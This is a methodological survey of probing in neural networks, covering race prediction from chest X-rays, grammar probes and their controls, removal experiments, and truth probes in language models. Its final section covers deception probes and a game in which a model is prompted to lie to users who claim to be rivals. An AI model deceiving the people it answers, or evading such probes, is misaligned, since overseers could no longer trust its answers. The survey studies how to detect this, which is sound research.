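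Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, trained networks to predict race on two widely used collections and found that technical parameters used to take and process the images influenced the predictions. These effects partly reflected differences between racial groups in the original clinical data. This casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that the way hospitals imaged patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert was independent of race.

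One such parameter is the direction of the beam, which enters through the chest in an anteroposterior X-ray and through the back in a posteroanterior one. Hospitals often use anteroposterior X-rays for patients too ill to stand. In the data used in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' X-rays and 68.9% of Black patients' were anteroposterior. By the formula for a yes/no cue, direction alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.535. A parameter can thus shift a network's race predictions noticeably while accounting for very little of its accuracy.

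The generative study also looked for visible features associated with a network's predictions of race. The network tended to predict more strongly that a patient was Black when the collarbones appeared lower relative to the tops of the lungs. Reviewers suggested lung disease as a possible explanation, and the study warns that the findings may be confounded. Posture and the angle of the beam can also change where the collarbones appear. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounds. Such descriptions can suggest candidate cues, but to establish that a cue explains most of an AUROC of 0.98, researchers would have to remove or balance it and see the score collapse. So far, nobody has identified a cue whose removal or balancing has this effect for whole chest X-rays.

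### Whether diagnostic networks use race

Researchers trained all of these networks to predict race, but the medical concern is about networks trained to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, but their study does not test that claim. They base it on earlier reports of unequal performance, such as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021), which found that networks were more likely to wrongly classify Black patients as healthy.

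In *Reading Race*, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its activations. This probe scored 0.80 to 0.86. They also probed a network trained to recognise individual patients and obtained 0.83 to 0.90, but that test is less informative because recognising patients requires the same people in the training and test images. The probe could have learned the race of each person the network recognised.

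Even the disease probe needs a negative control, which Glocker and colleagues provided by comparing diagnostic networks with one trained only on everyday photographs. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, race could be decoded about as well from the photograph network as from networks trained for a single disease. Learning to diagnose had apparently added little or no information about race.

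*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) tested whether networks from which race could be predicted more accurately were also less fair. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, demographic attribute, training method and settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. The correlation between these two measures was 0.71 for race among networks detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age among networks deciding whether an X-ray was free of disease.

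The preprint's abstract says this confirms that medical AI uses demographic shortcuts. The university's account (Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*) says only that the models may be using them, which the evidence supports better. Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode race without using it. Their comparison is more informative than a single probe because it shows that unfairness rises with decodability across many networks. But a training method or setting could affect both. Some of the methods deliberately remove group information, and others give more weight to under-represented groups.

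The correlation may still help a hospital choose a network, because networks with less decodable demographic information were often the fairest at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Fairness at the original hospital was a poor predictor of fairness elsewhere, and the two were negatively correlated in five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the same correlation in a newer type of model, which encoded more information about race than radiologists could detect and had larger fairness gaps than they did.

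Sutariya and Petersen instead trained diagnostic networks on altered MIMIC-CXR images. They cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, or evened out the local contrast. They then probed each network for race on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The gap in the last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups.

| Preparation of the images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Disease, CheXpert | Gap between races, CheXpert |
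| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen decoded race much less accurately than *Reading Race* did, even from unaltered images. They used one frontal X-ray per patient and a MIMIC-CXR test set with equal numbers of each disease in each racial group, so their probe had fewer indirect cues to race.

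They recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcut learning, since it made race less decodable at the second hospital with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But cropping made no difference to decodability at the first hospital, so the probe may have just transferred less well to the second. The results in the last column also weaken the evidence for a link between decodability and unfairness. Masking reduced decodability most but slightly widened the gap, while evening out the contrast narrowed the gap without changing decodability. These differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error for the gaps.

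How researchers measure unfairness also affects the conclusion. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. None had a significant racial difference in AUROC. But at the threshold for calling an image positive, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease at the first hospital and 6 at the second. The classifiers ranked patients equally well within each race but gave one group higher scores overall.

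The same pattern appeared when the classifiers used activations from a network with random weights. A racial gap in error rates is therefore not evidence that a network learned about race from training on images. The equal AUROCs also don't show that the classifiers ignore race. Adding a fixed amount to every Black patient's score would change the error rates for Black patients but not their ranking relative to one another, so their AUROC would stay the same. Lotfinia and colleagues observed this pattern. Differences in age, illness or beam direction could produce the same shift.

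Lotter tested one of those alternatives by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views, without using any information about race. The gap in underdiagnosis narrowed, so some of it came through the way hospitals had taken the images, whether or not the networks also used race.

More direct tests would alter the information about race and check whether the diagnosis changes. Brown and colleagues' "shortcut testing", which Lotfinia and colleagues describe, does this during training by making a network learn a demographic attribute alongside the disease, to assess whether shortcuts contribute to unequal performance. Ma and colleagues' counterfactual test is another option, but it depends on an image generator that changes only race. This is hard to verify while nobody knows which features of an X-ray the networks use to recognise race.

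## Grammar probes: readable information, random controls and removal

Language model researchers had already faced the difference between decodable and used information in a dispute about grammar. A language model learns to predict words from their context, without grammatical labels. From about 2015, researchers trained probes to read properties such as part of speech, tense and grammatical number from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, and soon afterwards from the layers of deeper networks. The probes were very accurate, reaching about 97% for parts of speech in a model called ELMo, and many researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned to represent grammar.

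Word identity is a confound. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe that recognises the word can give it the tag it had in the training examples, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. Context matters only for words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get on word identity alone. They used ELMo, which processes a sentence with two layers of LSTMs, networks that take in one word at a time and update an internal state. Their control task has four steps:

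1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur in real text.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Compare its accuracy with the accuracy on the real tags:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

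The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang's tags remove the grammar but keep the confound, so they test for it better than Wu and Zhang's random labels for faces, which removed the suspected confound along with everything else.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
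| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes looked equally good on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe could memorise nearly any tag for nearly any word. The problem was worse for syntax. A nonlinear probe correctly identified the word each word grammatically depends on 92.3% of the time, but it scored slightly higher, 93.0%, on a control task in which each word followed an arbitrary rule such as "attach to the last word in the sentence".

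A high score on random tags shows only that a probe could have memorised the real ones, so selectivity doesn't measure how much of the 97% is due to memory rather than grammar. It is more useful for choosing between probes. If two are equally accurate, the more selective one is better evidence about the network. Linear probes were the most selective, but even they memorised a lot.

Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that fixed random tags create a task unlike natural language, one best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption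 that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. The objection is fair, because activations do contain the word's identity, and a probe that uses it is still reading information from the network. But the control task is still a good test of whether a probe can exploit word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long description, which raises the count even if the probe is accurate.

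The control also has to match the suspected confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so position is the confound. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they detected more than position.

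### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is another negative control. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on four tasks, including language modelling and translation, with an LSTM with random weights. They used probes to predict parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer categories that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. Probes on the untrained network scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best language model for parts of speech and within 8 for supertags.

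The gap widened when they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences. The best model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below every trained one, and even below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserved the identity of nearby words, so that a probe with enough examples could memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words from the activations. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The grammar probes had therefore reached similar scores on trained and untrained networks in different ways, probably relying much more on memorised word combinations in the untrained network.

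Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern when they combined the two controls. They fed ELMo's trained word vectors into an untrained LSTM and fitted linear probes for parts of speech.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

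Training the network raised the probe's accuracy on the second layer by just 0.3 points. But word identity was harder to read there, and the probe predicted the real tags as well as before. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something the network had learned. The same reasoning casts doubt on the common view that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, since the first layer's small lead could come from word identity being easier to read there.

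Random networks also pose a problem for sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often have a language model describe what activates each feature, then test whether a language model can use the description to recognise text that activates it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was larger for small models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise, so the measure does detect a complete absence of structure.

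Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a handful of words, while those in trained networks covered a wider range of words in later layers. A description such as "the word *river*" can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in language, which the autoencoder then correctly finds. They don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless, but their result shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation.

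Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions roughly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with individual features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). However, training can still meaningfully change a direction that stays close to its starting point. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8, 36% of the direction's squared length can come from training.

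In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Information a task cannot use

Even a selective probe on a trained network shows only that a property is decodable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked what happens to a property that is useless for a network's task. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one dataset, they selected sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose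 an answer. They built similar datasets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and compared networks trained on each dataset with networks trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

| Property probed (chance 50%) | Varied in training | Constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

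These figures are for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, and the other networks gave similar results. Memorising words can't explain the scores, because the relevant verbs and nouns differed between the probes' training and test sentences.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of text. When training started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy for this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

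A network can preserve information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks preserved less of this information.

### Removing a property step by step

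Activation ablation can test whether a network uses such a property. The usual tool is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For a property with two values, it works like this:

1. Fit a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations h. Let ŵ be its direction, scaled to length 1.
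2. Remove the component of h along that direction: h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so it can no longer distinguish them.
3. Fit a new classifier to h′. It will often succeed, because other directions may also carry information about the property.
4. Remove its direction too, and repeat until no new linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

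Each round removes one direction from the space, or several if the property has more than two values. After 35 rounds, linear classifiers that had distinguished "male" from "female" words perfectly were right only 49.3% of the time. A small nonlinear network was still right 85.0% of the time, so the method had removed only the information that a linear classifier could use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They removed one grammatical property at a time from its last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In the first set of tests, the word to predict was visible in the input, and the intact model was right 94% of the time.

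| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
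| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could read where phrases begin and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. The evidence that the model uses a property is strongest for the 12 broad parts of speech, because removing them lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 4.

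The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues include them among the properties important for word prediction. Removing them meant taking out 738 directions from activation vectors that have only 768 entries in this version of BERT, which destroys nearly all the information in the vectors. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. By the researchers' own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

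The method can also remove information correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose to 97.3%, about as high as expected given that adding labels to intact activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. With grammatical relations restored, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

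With the word hidden and part-of-speech information removed, BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect a model that has lost part-of-speech information to choose words of the wrong grammatical class, and general damage would not obviously produce this error. But English has very few determiners, so a direction that marks determiners may be hard to tell apart from one that marks "the" and "a". Word identity can therefore confound the removal experiment too.

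### Refitting the probe after ablation

Many researchers test whether a network needs some information by removing only the one direction their probe found and seeing whether performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the result is inconclusive either way unless the ablation has removed the information, which they can check by fitting a new probe.

Suppose a network stores a property y, which is 0 or 1, in two places:

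h = (y, y)

The probe happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without error. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, and stays the same if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y is still present in both cases.

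One projection would be enough here if it removed the diagonal, which is the direction between the average activations for y = 0 and y = 1, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both cases would then land on the same point, and no probe could tell them apart. A trained probe often finds a different direction because it gives more weight to less noisy coordinates. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and disturbed the remaining information less.

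The choice of removal method can change the result of an amnesic probing experiment. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions did more damage than iterative projection in two of three cases, which would count as no evidence that the model uses the information. This didn't happen when the targeted removal used the difference between averages or LEACE.

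Jiang trained five types of small network on three tasks, with four training runs for each combination of network and task. In the parity task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the second task, it tracks how a series of shuffles has rearranged three objects, and in the third, it counts how many brackets are open. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs.

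On parity and shuffling, removing one direction had cost the networks at most 4.9% of their performance, which suggested that they hardly used the readable information. Jiang then used iterative projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in a layer, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. The loss is a share of the network's accuracy above chance:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

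The conclusion reversed, because in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random subspaces. The bracket results were harder to interpret because removing 100 random dimensions also did damage on that task. When only 32 dimensions were removed, the relative loss for a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random dimensions.

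These results are convincing only where the removal worked. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the 100-dimension limit before new probes fell to chance. For an LSTM on parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate after removal, although the network had lost 0.97 of its performance. By Jiang's own argument, such a loss doesn't show that the network needed the removed information, because it may have been unable to read what remained. The random subspaces also matched the removed ones in size, but not in how much the activations varied within them.

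The clearest support comes from Mamba-2, a type of network that updates a running state as it reads. On parity, removing an average of 66 dimensions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.7%, close to chance, and the network lost 0.97 of its performance. Removing random subspaces caused no loss. But in one run of Mamba, a related network, a new probe also fell nearly to chance and the network's performance didn't drop. That network could solve the task without linearly readable parity information in the layer, though this method can't rule out that it encoded parity nonlinearly.

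Removing a direction can also have no effect because the direction was poorly chosen. In a larger, pretrained Mamba, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one, so removing the probe's direction changed very little. The loss was 0.02%, but it rose to an average of 0.89 when Jiang removed 256 dimensions, compared with 0.01 for 256 random dimensions.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

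Researchers can also replace part of an activation, for example to change a game-playing model's internal board state, and see whether the output changes as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the output can change as intended even when the network doesn't normally use the replaced part.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

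h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit does all the work. The first contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Now patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, using activations from a run with input x′:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

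The output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for instance, the patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 5. The patch does this by using information from the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. This gives the false impression that the network keeps its input in v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence names Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some components detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use that signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction that would make the model rank the wrong name above the right one when they patched it from a sentence with the names in the opposite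 order.

They searched an intermediate layer that the earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream, which is the running total of all the layers' outputs and must carry the signal. A score above 100% in the table means that, on average, the patch reversed the model's preference.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name |
| --- | --- |
| Whole intermediate layer | −8% |
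| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% |

One direction in the intermediate layer seemed to have a large effect, but replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output, most of its effect vanished. Removing that part should make little difference if the representation is faithful, and it did make little difference for the direction in the residual stream.

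They expect the problem to be common in such layers. This one has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. A search for directions that change the answer can easily combine some of these dimensions with a dormant direction.

The distinction is less clear in the three-unit example, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes v the working direction and the other two a disconnected and dormant pair, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which working direction is the real one. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Evidence about what those components do can therefore help determine whether a successful patch used the model's normal mechanism.

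## Truth probes: when truth and the expected answer coincide

The main alternative explanation for a grammar probe's success is word identity. There are many more for a truth probe's success, because true sentences also tend to be probable, familiar and widely believed, and are often what the prompt leads a model to say. A probe that detected truth itself in a language model's activations would let people check the model's answers instead of trusting them, so researchers have tried several ways to separate truth from these other properties.

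### Searching for truth without labels

People can label a statement as true or false only if they know the answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a rule of logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

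L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50%.

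Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations did not fall; it was 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after. So, at least in this model, the probe was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

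The method assumes that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Take a feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. When h = 1, the loss is

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

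and it is also 0 when h = 0. The loss is therefore perfect even if h has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such feature, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many training runs, the probe instead sorted the prompts by the added word without error. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might also have been detecting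 whether Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer.

In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question, but its examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, while still doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that ignore consistency usually gave the right answers in this experiment. In general, though, CCS and one of these methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the consistency condition contributes little.

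The experiments refute the claim that consistency is enough to identify what a model knows. They don't show that CCS finds the wrong feature in ordinary data, because these prompts made the competing feature unusually prominent, and an instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that once normalisation has removed the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent one must be knowledge.

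### Negation and probability

Probes trained with labels also did poorly on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) followed Azaria and Mitchell's method, training small nonlinear probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and testing them on a topic left out of training. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation did affect the probes' output, but not nearly enough. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

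They also tested CCS on simple sentences paired with their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but these figures come from a nonlinear probe, which can often distinguish two groups of activations even when they have the same average and spread.

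Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably produce better probes, but they doubt it could isolate truth. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and among those, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Consistency can't separate these properties either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1, as CCS requires.

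In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether truth probes might be detecting how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. For their statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because LLaMA-2-70B gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Probability is therefore a much poorer guide to truth in a dataset that combines statements with their negations.

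Adding the negated city statements to the training data made probes more accurate on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. For comparison, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely. Those probes did worse than chance where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes were probably not detecting only probability.

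The evidence that the model uses the truth direction is less clear. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured how the model's verdict changed. For false statements,

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") in the model's output. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-13B. Some directions come from logistic regression, and others are the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

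| Training data for the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City statements and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The third row weakens the case, because a direction learned from text that was neither true nor false had much of the same effect as the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because they ran the interventions on affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. The negated statements would have been a better test, since pushing the model towards "probable" there should make it less likely to answer "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark also concede that their simple,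 uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed".

### One truth direction or several

If a model has a single direction for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Marks and Tegmark found some such transfer. In their two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

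Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much less transfer between datasets when probes had to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They trained a linear probe on each of seven question-answering datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes for general factual questions transferred fairly well to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not. A probe trained on six datasets at once still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself.

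Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Calling them orthogonal is an exaggeration, because a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Noise in fitting also makes two probes look less alike than the features they detect. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence, but it doesn't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark. A probe can predict whether an answer is correct from signs that the question is hard, and those signs may well differ between arithmetic and biology.

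There are other statements that a model could not know to be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote such statements with made-up names, for example "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. A high score from a two-way truth probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has any information about the statement.

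Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained probes to distinguish three classes, which did much better. They found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and concluded that models encode truth and falsehood separately, along with a third signal for "neither". But the invented names are a confound. Each direction had to separate its class from both of the others, so the "true" and "false" directions could both include a component for familiar names. That shared component would keep them from being exact opposites even if truth and falsehood lay on a single line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for tests using more natural examples, such as facts that emerged after the models' training.

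### Truth for allies, lies for rivals

Several studies have found that deception probes can score below chance on models trained or prompted to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score this low while the truth remains easy to decode. A below-chance score therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

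In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't predict the bit just by detecting which letter comes next.

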